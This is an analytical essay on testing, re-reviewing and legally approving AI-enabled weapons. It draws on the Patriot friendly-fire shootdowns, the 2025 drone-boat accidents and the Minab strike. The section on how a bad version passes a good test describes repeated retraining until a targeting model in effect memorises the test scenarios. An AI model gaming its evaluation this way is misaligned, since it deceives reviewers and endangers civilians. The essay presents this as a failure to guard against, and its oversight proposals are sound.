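If an army flies 100 drone patrols a day and each drone meets 20 civilian vehicles, even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 vehicles will lead to one wrongful attack every five days on average.

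A low overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for a rare type of vehicle. If one vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance, 30,000 encounters include only about 30 ambulances. By the same rule, 30 trials without an error show only that the drone fires on fewer than one ambulance in ten. Showing that the error rate for ambulances is as low as the overall rate would take 30,000 error-free encounters with ambulances.

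### Why war breaks the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Testers can easily produce 1,000 encounters by changing the light and the camera angle in one simulated scene. But if the drone recognises the ambulance in one version, it will probably recognise it in nearly all of them, so the 1,000 encounters may provide little more evidence than one. Errors also cluster in war, because every drone in the fleet runs the same software and may fly through the same dust storm.

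The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the drone's actual use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the software will receive. They knew of no way to use a reliability figure measured in one environment to predict reliability in another. An army can try to match its tests to a particular desert, but it can't know what vehicles, weather and jamming the drone will encounter in a future war.

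The argument about clean trials became well known through civil aviation, where the most critical systems are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. They assumed a constant chance of failure and noted that a changing one would require even more testing.

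Rare faults can remain even when testers repair every fault they find, because the frequent ones show up first and the rest take increasingly long to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from the testing of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

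A repair can also introduce a new fault. If the patrol drone makes its first error in trial 29,000 and engineers change the software, the earlier trials tested a different version, so the testers cannot run another 1,000 and report a total of 30,000.

### Can simulation or proof replace the trials?

An army can hold a weapon to a lower standard than an airliner, and it can run 30,000 simulated encounters overnight. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible. They also rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence that can be collected about it.

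But they warned that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the "oracle", which decides whether each result is correct. Another million simulated encounters would not help if the patrol drone's simulator draws every red cross too sharply.

Engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that the software meets a written specification for every possible input, without having to count trials. This suits a rule such as "never fire when the reported position is outside the marked area". However, Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof covers a formal description of a system, not the system in the real world. If an enemy feeds the drone a false position, it could fire on a village outside the area while its software still met the specification. Nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show an ambulance either, so engineers have no complete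 specification to prove the software against.

Ashmore, a British defence scientist, is more optimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), he shows that people can usefully quantify software reliability in at least one realistic case, though probably not in every case. He warns that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where reliability can be quantified. The drone's reviewer therefore has good reason to ask for error rates as well as completed checklists. Simulation and proof can give her strong evidence about area and time limits, but much weaker evidence about what the camera will recognise.

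### Conditions nobody tested

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which software is used and those in its training and tests. The software doesn't necessarily stop or give a warning when this happens. It may keep assigning labels with high confidence while more and more of them are wrong.

A well-known example is a 2021 US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reports an account of the test by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right only about 25% of the time, but its confidence was about 90%.

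About 75 in every 100 identifications were wrong, whereas the system's confidence implied about 10. These errors would be especially dangerous in the patrol drone, which would treat the false matches as strong and fire.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. That seems fair, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account does not show which change caused the failure. The article also gives no sample size.

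Recognition software has improved much since 2021, so the 25% figure doesn't show what current systems can do. Later results still show large drops in accuracy when conditions get worse. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Military Times reported these figures, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

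The closest results from 2025 concern planning more than recognition. In DASH-2, an Air Force experiment, AI tools quickly produced plans of attack, some of which would not have worked. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, an officer gave the example of a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target in cloudy weather. He expected later versions to account for such factors. A reviewer who knew little about weapon sensors could easily have approved the plan.

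A careful reviewer could probably have foreseen the 2021 failure by comparing the angles of the missiles in the training images with the angles from which the Air Force planned to look for them. Getting the missing images is harder. Defense One points out that developers can photograph pedestrians far more easily than Chinese or Russian missiles, so they increasingly train on artificial images. A reviewer may therefore know exactly what the tests leave out and still be unable to get a realistic test.

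She may also overlook a condition because nobody thinks of it as a condition. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, discusses an American Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud in 1991. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. Patriot's software had a small timing error that grew the longer the system ran, and this battery had been running for about 100 hours. The designers had expected crews to move the system often and run it for only a few hours at a time. More trials of a few hours each would not have revealed the danger, but one very long trial might have.

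### Tricks an enemy invents

The rule of three assumes that encounters are random, so it does not hold when an enemy chooses them. Suppose a pattern of stripes makes the patrol drone mistake a lorry for a tank. The pattern might never appear in 30,000 trials, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on any lorry he wants the drone to destroy. If he captures a drone, he can test as many patterns on it as he likes.

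Reviewers can foresee obvious tricks, such as painting a red cross on a tank. This violates the law of war, but some soldiers may do it anyway. If a drone always holds fire on a red cross, it will not attack those tanks. If engineers relax the rule, the drone may fire on real ambulances. More testing will not remove this dilemma, but a reviewer can make sure that a commander decides what to do about it before anyone launches the drone.

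Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and vulnerability to enemies are design problems, not operator problems. The advocacy group wants the Pentagon to certify weapons before it awards contracts, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in the field. The argument is strong when the design is flawed, for instance when a drone accepts radio commands without checking who sent them. But certification can't cover tricks that an enemy devises afterward.

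### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot missile system shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its crew can approve each shot or switch to automatic mode, in which the system fires unless somebody stops it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it probably destroyed all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

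The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how Patriot's software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" signal and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

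The British board of inquiry found many contributing factors. Patriot's criteria for recognising these missiles covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a landing aircraft could meet them. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, which encourages automation bias, but had given them little practice with false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The Tornado's equipment for answering the signal had also failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display.

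The second aircraft was a US Navy F-18, and a new precaution contributed to its loss. After the Tornado incident, commanders kept the launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor detected and hit the F-18.

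Tests and exercises had given plenty of warning. The Defense Science Board said the friend-or-foe system's poor performance was "not exactly a surprise", because it had shown up in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that there had not been enough support to fix it. Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recalls that early studies found the system's automatic mode too brittle to use against ordinary aircraft. Crews reported near misses in the 1991 Gulf War, and similar incidents occurred in later operational tests.

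Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the automatic mode. Hawley says that after the shootdowns, one of the army's investigators told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened". His account of his own foresight deserves some caution, but the Defense Science Board independently confirms that the army knew about the friend-or-foe problem.

People at several levels had assumed that other parts of the system would work. Crews assumed that the software's classifications were right. The board also criticised a general assumption that air defence systems routinely share data, when the necessary links did not exist. The Royal Air Force had a procedure for aircraft whose friend-or-foe equipment had failed, but aircrew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

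The inquiries reached different conclusions. US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules, FlightGlobal reported. An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case, which Hawley regards as hindsight bias. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. A general described the job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that more control is enough, because people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works.

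Reviewers could not have discovered the risk by counting errors. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimates that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft would be a rate of one in a million. Reviewers would have needed about three million trials without an error to show beforehand that the rate was lower than that.

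But better review could have caught most of the causes. A reviewer could have read the missile criteria and asked which friendly aircraft would meet them. She could also have requested a trial in which a friendly aircraft did not answer the signal and the battery had lost contact with headquarters. She could have insisted that a power fault or interference should not be enough to get an aircraft shot down, even though no reviewer could have predicted the fault in that particular Tornado or the interference when an F-18 was nearby.

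The F-18 case is harder because commanders introduced the standby procedure during the war, so someone would have had to check within days how it worked with automatic mode. A short drill with simulated missiles could have revealed the problem. The case is one reason why a change in how a system is used may call for another review.

The army had not fully learned from this by 2017, when Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. The U.S. Navy had a comparable accident in December 2024, when one of its cruisers shot down a friendly F-18, without killing anyone, and nearly hit another. The Navy found that poor cohesion across the carrier's strike group had contributed to the misidentification.

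### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

Three mishaps with American drone boats in 2025 also involved interactions between systems and people. None involved an attack, but a weapon could fail in the same ways.

In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and stopped. Crews worked overnight to tow them to shore. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported the incident, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes its account. Stopping is sensible when one boat rejects its inputs, but a group of boats stopping at once can endanger other ships.

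The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, though its personnel complained in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military. Anduril told Reuters that the failures Reuters had documented were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. Hundreds of tests are too few to show that such failures are rare, though they may be. Even 300 tests without a fault would show only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

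On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea off California when the drone suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Others rescued him. The Navy's preliminary finding was an "inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* quotes a more detailed account, in which someone at the dock disabled a safety lock by mistake and the autonomy software then switched on. The software had a rule to stay 80 metres from all other objects, so the drone tried to move away from the boat it was tied to. If this is right, the rule worked as its designers intended, and the captain had no way to take control.

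In July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit the stalled one from the side and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the boats as a BlackSea craft and a Corsair, made by BlackSea's rival Saronic.

A source told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused the June and July accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' systems and outside autonomy software. The Pentagon paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. The company said it stood behind its product's safety.

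Testing exposed these failures. The Pentagon described its trials as "competitive and iterative", and finding a fault in a test of an unarmed boat is much better than finding it in battle. But whoever checked the plans beforehand missed the faults. Even without much knowledge of software, a reviewer with a list of its rules could have asked what "stay 80 metres from everything" would mean for a boat on a tow rope, and whether each boat would avoid another that had stopped in front of it.

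She would have been less likely to predict the exact communication faults, because each company may understand only its own part. Testers can find such faults by connecting the real systems early and involving the people who will use them. *Machine Failing* argues that accidents are more likely when operators can give feedback only at the final stage of testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. A dock worker who tried the safety lock on an early version might have pointed out that it was easy to disable by mistake.

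### The Minab school strike

The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed over 170 people, mostly students, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The campaign used Maven to help select targets, but Maven was decision-support software and people approved the strikes, so Minab was not a case of an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target.

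The causes are disputed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation that points to an ageing target database and a missed note identifying the building as a school. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* blames the pace of operations, saying nobody took the time to check recent satellite images. Other critics blame over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The New York Times has reported that a US investigation found the United States responsible, but the Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

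Human approval did not prevent the strike. Witnesses told Congress in September that such approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If the main cause was old data, testing the software's decision algorithm would probably not have revealed it, because software can correctly process a wrong entry. Reviewing the database, which Congress's auditors had already criticised in 2020, might have revealed the problem.

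The patrol drone could have the same problem. Testers would normally load an accurate map of the test range, so the drone would avoid every protected building on it. In war, it might carry a ten-year-old map. To catch this, a reviewer would have to compare a sample of the army's maps with recent images, and somebody would have to repeat the comparison for as long as the drone was in use.

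## When must a changed weapon be reviewed again?

The patrol drone's test results can go out of date for reasons other than old maps. They apply to one version of the software, used in a particular way against an enemy with particular tactics, and all three may change within months. An army can't repeat every test after every change without always flying old software, but if it repeats none, it will soon be flying a weapon that nobody has reviewed.

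Even a small change to a neural network can matter, because most of its learned weights contribute to most of its decisions. Training it to ignore bulldozers also alters how it scores ambulances, whereas in hand-written software an engineer can often correct one rule and leave the others alone. The Department of Defense adds that no underlying theory of machine learning lets testers infer how a system will behave in conditions between those they have tested. In a separate guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) warns that rapid configuration changes make it even harder to generalise from any particular test.

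### Updates, retraining and learning during use

In a planned update, engineers know which lines they changed and why. In version 3 of the drone's software, for example, they deliberately lowered how certain the drone must be before it fires. Weapons can now receive such updates while in service. The US Navy updated the software of its Aegis combat system at sea in 2024, according to *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*.

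Version 4 came from retraining on field data. The engineers chose the new pictures, but the training process set the weights, so they can list the pictures they added but not what changed as a result. Field data can also carry the earlier version's mistakes into the new one. Suppose version 3 destroyed an ambulance and logged it as a troop carrier. If nobody corrects the label before the picture goes into the training set, version 4 will be trained to classify ambulances of that model as troop carriers.

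A weapon that learns during use changes without a new release to test. The Department of Defense warns that such a system can "drift" away from the performance it needs. It can also undergo "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. The danger is greatest for rare but important situations, because everyday experience doesn't refresh the training for them. A drone that spent three months over empty desert might forget what a red cross means. Each drone would also learn from different experiences, so testing one would reveal little about the rest.

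The Department nevertheless sees a drawback to banning this kind of learning, since a weapon that can't adapt may lose to an enemy who can. The problem doesn't arise for the patrol drone because its software stays fixed between releases.

### What evidence carries over to the next version?

Testers can reuse some of their work. The easiest way is regression testing, which means running the old tests on the new version to see whether anything has stopped working.

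The total score on these tests can hide new mistakes. Suppose versions 3 and 4 each handle 4,900 of 5,000 recorded scenes correctly. Version 4 may still have corrected 60 of version 3's mistakes and made 60 new ones. A reviewer can look at those 60 new mistakes in half an hour, and they are the best guide to what the retraining did. But regression tests can't find a fault that the old scenes never covered. The Department also warns that learning during use is a bigger problem when testers can't easily run regression tests for the effects of drift.

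Evidence about a component can remain valid if engineers have isolated the component from the parts that changed. Suppose the code that forbids firing outside the marked area is separate from the image classifier and depends only on the drone's position. If neither that code nor the navigation system has changed, the earlier proof that the rule works still holds, though a quick test of the assembled drone is sensible.

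The ban on firing near people on foot depends on the network to detect them. Even if the rule is identical in versions 3 and 4, the old test results are very weak evidence that it still works after the network is retrained. A reviewer who hears that "the safety rules haven't changed" should ask where each rule gets its information.

Post-acceptance testing continues after the army has taken delivery. It can include conditions that the original range couldn't reproduce, such as local dust and vehicles, and it provides recent evidence about the version in service. The Department lists it as a way to help with ethics, changing missions and learning systems. Because this testing happens after approval, somebody must have the authority to withdraw that approval if the results are bad.

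### A growth curve for the patrol drone

A performance growth curve plots how a system improves from one version to the next. Managers like these curves because they show whether the work is succeeding and roughly when the system might be ready.

Suppose testers run each version of the drone through 10,000 encounters with vehicles it should leave alone, including ten with ambulances. The second column below is the growth curve. The fourth gives each version's true chance of firing on an ambulance, which the testers don't know.

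| Version | Wrongly fired on | Referred to a person | True chance of firing on an ambulance | Chance that the test shows no ambulance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 5% | 60% |
| 2 | 40 | 2,500 | 1% | 90% |
| 3 | 60 | 700 | 2% | 82% |
| 4 | 15 | 600 | 20% | 11% |

The curve shows wrong engagements falling from 400 to 15, with a small rise in version 3, which refers fewer doubtful cases to the overworked soldier at the radio. An official who saw only this curve would approve version 4.

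But version 4 is ten times as likely as version 3 to fire on an ambulance, perhaps because the new pictures included many troop carriers built on the same chassis. This barely affects the curve, because in a test with ten ambulances version 4 will fire on about two, and it has made far fewer mistakes with vans and tractors. In about one such test in nine, it will fire on none of the ten, and even a reviewer who reads the full list of errors will see no sign of the problem.

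Testers can remedy this by plotting a separate curve for each kind of vehicle that the drone must never attack, with enough encounters to make each curve meaningful. In 300 encounters with ambulances, version 3 would fire on about six and version 4 on about 60, a difference too large to overlook.

Extending the curve to version 5 is also risky because retraining can undo an earlier repair. Growth curves suit machines whose repairs last. If engineers replace a weak bolt, for example, the new bolt stays strong while they work on the engine. The Department's guidebook recommends growth curves for problems of test coverage but does not list them among the methods for systems that learn in use.

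### How a bad version passes a good test

A curve can also rise because the testers keep using the same scenarios. Suppose the army requires a version to complete 300 encounters with ambulances without firing on any of them. By the rule of three, passing would show with 95% confidence that the drone fires on fewer than 1% of ambulances. A version that fires on 1% still has about a 5% chance of passing.

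That is a reasonable risk for one version, but engineers who fail will change something and try again. Suppose they submit 20 versions, none of them any better:

1. Each version has a 95% chance of failing, as it should.
2. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%.
3. The chance that at least one passes is therefore about 64%.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Each retraining may change which ambulances the system gets wrong, until one version makes errors only on ambulances that are not among the 300. The army then fields that version, and its test report accurately shows no errors.

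The 64% figure is calculated as if the 20 results were independent. Very similar versions tend to pass or fail together, which makes a lucky pass less likely. But engineers who know the scenarios can make a lucky pass more likely by training the drone on pictures of the exact ambulances it got wrong, until it has in effect memorised the test.

The best protection is a set of scenarios that the developers have never seen. An independent team should write them and tell the developers what kind of mistake the drone made, but not which scenario exposed it. Once the developers have seen a scenario, it can become a regression test, but the team needs a new one for the next approval.

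The army can also require any version that passes to pass again on 300 new encounters. A version that fires on 1% of ambulances would pass both tests only about once in 400 attempts, so the chance that at least one of the 20 passes falls from 64% to about 5%. Each version that passes the first test then needs twice as many encounters, which adds little expense in a simulator but a lot with real vehicles.

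The test report should at least give the number of attempts. A pass on the twentieth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first, and an official can't tell them apart without that number.

### Can lawyers review a weapon that keeps learning?

Lundgren and Wood think a state could not lawfully field a weapon that rewrites its own programming while in use. But a 2023 paper on legal reviews of learning weapons concludes that a state may field such a weapon and review it repeatedly in service, though only within limits that depend on how much legal risk the weapon's capacity to learn creates.

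The paper starts from Article 36, which requires a review during the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. On a plain reading, reviewers would have to predict everything the weapon might learn, including its response to every enemy trick, before anyone used it. According to the paper, this is probably impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems.

Many scholars therefore favour periodic reviews after fielding. These reviews have some legal basis, because states that review weapons generally treat a significantly modified weapon as a new one, and it shouldn't matter whether the modification came from an engineer or from the weapon's own learning. But Article 36 is meant to keep unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield, and a periodic review may come too late to do that. If a drone's behaviour changes on Monday and lawyers review it on Friday, the drone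 could attack targets for four days before anyone reviews the change.

Under the paper's solution, reviewers must assess both what the weapon does now and anything it could reasonably learn to do before the next review. If they can be confident about that whole range, there is never an unreviewed period, and the series of reviews can satisfy Article 36. If they can't, engineers have to restrict what the weapon can learn, or the army has to review it sooner.

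The paper also distinguishes harmless learning from learning that calls for a new review. A weapon may get better at a fixed task, such as aiming ahead of a moving target, as long as this does not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. It may not learn to fire closer to civilians than the original review assumed, even if it would then destroy more targets. Once learning changes the kind or degree of danger to civilians, a person must reconsider whether the state is taking all feasible precautions.

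This reasoning is convincing as law, but reviewers still face the hardest technical problem, which is predicting what the weapon might learn, even if only over a week instead of a lifetime. It can also be hard to tell whether a learned change is harmless. A drone that learns to aim further ahead of a moving lorry will hit more lorries, but its misses will also land further up the road, perhaps near a bus. The safest arrangement is probably an outer layer of rules that the learning software cannot alter, so that lawyers can review those rules instead of everything the weapon might learn.

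Even then, reviewers would need access to drones in the middle of a war, and if every drone learns separately, they might have to examine each one. Researchers are working on weapons that report their own significant changes. That would help, but somebody would have to test whether the weapons report the right changes.

### When the weapon is the same but people know more

Most rules on renewed review apply when a weapon or its use changes. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) describes a case these rules would not cover.

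In his invented example, an army uses autonomous drones in one region for a month. The drones kill several civilians because a pattern on traditional local clothing confuses the software when seen from a certain angle. The testers had included regional clothing, but not seen from that angle. Several platoons have similar incidents, and each commander may dismiss his own as a freak accident.

Neither the drone nor the region changed during that month. The fault was there from the first day, so a rule that requires a new review after a modification would never apply. But people could now know about the fault. Kwik calls this change in knowledge an "epistemic transformation" and thinks it should be enough to reopen a legal assessment.

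Kwik's framework has two mechanisms. In the first, Iterative Review, lawyers treat every approval as provisional, keep collecting data after the weapon is fielded, and revise their conclusion when they learn something new. They might, for example, forbid using the drones wherever people commonly wear such clothing. Kwik expects this to take longer than the month in which the killings happened, so he adds a faster mechanism, Iterative Assessment in Deployment. Here, commanders monitor the weapon's effects on civilians and respond at once.

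For this to work, platoons must share reports with each other, so that a commander who has had one strange incident learns that neighbouring platoons have had the same one. They must also send the reports up the chain of command, so that a superior can restrict the drones everywhere and the legal reviewers can reconsider their approval. Kwik suggests that the weapons record all their inputs and outputs to help investigators.

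Commanders don't need to know the exact cause before they act. From the reports, they could work out that the errors involve local civilians, but not that a textile pattern causes them. In Kwik's view, one commander could reasonably stop using the drones, another could use them only after checking that no local civilians are present, and a third could keep them for defence in places without civilians. A fourth who only checks that nobody is wearing distinctive clothes would be acting unreasonably, because he is relying on a guess. Until they know more, commanders should assume the broadest plausible explanation.

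Kwik's framework is "not intended to represent a binding legal obligation" under current law, and he acknowledges that the wording of Article 36 hardly supports a duty to keep reviewing a weapon after its adoption. He recommends the framework as best practice and a direction for future law. He also assumes that an army acts in good faith and has already done its ordinary tests and reviews.

Military manuals already cover much of this, and NATO's targeting cycle, for example, ends with an assessment phase, but practice is weaker. Kwik cites Hathaway and Khan's finding that American assessments after attacks lack resources, often rest on incomplete data, and mostly concern whether the attack achieved its military aim. In Kwik's other example, about software that advises officers on targets, only an outside organisation's report reveals that many approved targets were civilians. Reviewers should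 therefore look for reports from hospitals and aid groups as well as from soldiers.

Kwik points out that a commander who never learned of a risk cannot fairly be blamed for ignoring it. This gives armies an incentive not to collect reports, because their commanders would then never be to blame. That is a good argument for making reporting compulsory, even if the rest of the framework stays voluntary.

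### Who pays for the first failure?

The most serious objection to learning from experience is that it puts civilians at risk. Kwik compares his approach to the way regulators certify drugs, but people in a drug trial usually agree to take part and may benefit from the drug, while the villagers in his example neither agreed to take part nor stood to benefit.

Kwik accepts that his framework will not prevent the first failure. He argues that nobody can fairly be expected to foresee the unforeseeable, and that preventing the second failure is better than dismissing both. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 platoons each have one such killing, spread evenly over 30 days. Each commander sees a single accident, so without shared reports all 12 people die. If the platoons pool their reports and the army grounds the drones after the third killing, on about the eighth day, nine of the 12 will live.

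Saving nine lives is a strong reason to adopt the framework, but it doesn't justify the first three deaths. Whether it was acceptable to field the drones depends on how hard the army had looked for faults beforehand and what else it could have used. Reviewers should address those questions in the original review, and should not be more lenient because they have been promised a quick response later.

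The army can also limit the harm from the first failure by starting with a few drones in places with few civilians, as Regan and Davidovic recommend for AI weapons in general. Commanders tend to accept more unexplained incidents once they depend on a weapon, so the army can decide before the first launch how many will ground the fleet. It should probably ground the fleet after a single clear attack on an ambulance.

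### Putting advisers inside the companies

Field reports can reopen an approval, but they don't speed up the next review. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing and reviewing an AI system can take longer than its developer needs to build the next version. If the review begins only when the system is ready for use, the military's reviews always lag behind development. Any fault reviewers find also forces engineers to rework every later version built on the faulty one.

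They propose that the United States and other NATO countries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to give advice during development if the company wants it. Review would then run alongside development instead of waiting until the end, but they do not want it to be weaker. With the patrol drone, an adviser might have asked about ambulances before anyone trained version 1, when adding them would have taken a few days' work.

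The advisers may lose their independence. Someone who has spent a year helping a company solve its problems may struggle to see the product as an outsider would, and may hope for a job there. Boeing's experience with employees who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf is a reason for concern. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* also warns about the growing closeness between technology companies and armed forces, and argues that speed and scale now take priority over legal compliance.

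Wood and Hamilton's design partly addresses this worry. Their advisers support the company without adding oversight, so they have no power to approve a bad weapon. But this also limits what they can achieve, because a company can ignore advice it dislikes, or not ask for any if it has something to hide. Wood and Hamilton themselves say the idea is "no silver bullet".

The proposal would be safer with two additions. Nobody who advised on a weapon should later help to review it, and the final reviewers should receive the advice in writing, along with the company's response. If the adviser warned about ambulances and the company did nothing, the reviewers would know to check that problem first. However, companies may consult an adviser less freely if the reviewers will see her notes.

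### What should trigger a new review, and who should decide?

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 already requires a new senior review if a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those previously approved. The threshold for legal review seems to be lower, since a separate directive requires one for all new or modified weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

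"Substantially" is open to interpretation. The size of a code change is a poor measure, as the one-number change behind version 3 showed. A better measure is to run the old and new versions on the same scenes and count the decisions that differ, paying particular attention to those involving protected vehicles and people.

Small changes can also add up. If engineers compare each version only with the one before, 20 minor updates could produce a very different weapon without triggering a review. They should compare each version with the last one that passed a full review, which is also the more natural reading of the directive.

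The following triggers would cover the cases in this section:

| What happens | Example | What reviewers should do | Who decides whether use continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers change something that plays no part in attacks | A new battery display | Run the regression tests | The programme's test team |
| Engineers change a firing threshold or retrain the network | Versions 3 and 4 | Use fresh scenarios, and have a lawyer examine the decisions that changed | A test office outside the programme |
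| The army changes where or how it uses the weapon | A move from desert to farmland | Recalculate error rates for the new area and repeat the legal review | The officials who gave the original approval |
| The enemy finds a new trick | Red crosses on tanks | Test the trick and possible responses | The commander at first, then the test office |
| Someone learns of a wrongful attack or near miss | A drone locks on to an ambulance | Investigate, and check every unit with the same software | Any commander may stop use, but only the reviewers may resume it |
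| A fixed period passes | A year without a full review | Check the accumulated changes, the maps and the field reports | The officials who gave the original approval |

Developers should not decide whether their own change is minor, since they want to release it and may not know what else it altered. The test office should assume that any change to the targeting software needs a new review until a comparison with the previous version shows otherwise. A commander needs to be able to ground the drones immediately, without proving what went wrong, but she should not be able to return them to service alone, because she may want them for an upcoming operation.

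The incident repository in the Senate's draft would be useful partly because reviewers can respond to a near miss only if they hear about it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the defense bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. The White House is pushing for speed. After it ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defense secretary in a letter how he would limit the risks if the revision compressed testing or sped up fielding.

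Speed will sometimes be justified. If the enemy has learned to jam version 3, for example, soldiers may be in danger every day that version 4 waits for review. The army can prepare by keeping fresh test scenarios and a review team ready, so that the wait lasts days instead of months. Until the review is complete, it can also limit version 4 to areas without civilians. It should keep the last approved version ready to reload, so that a commander who stops version 4 still has a version to use.
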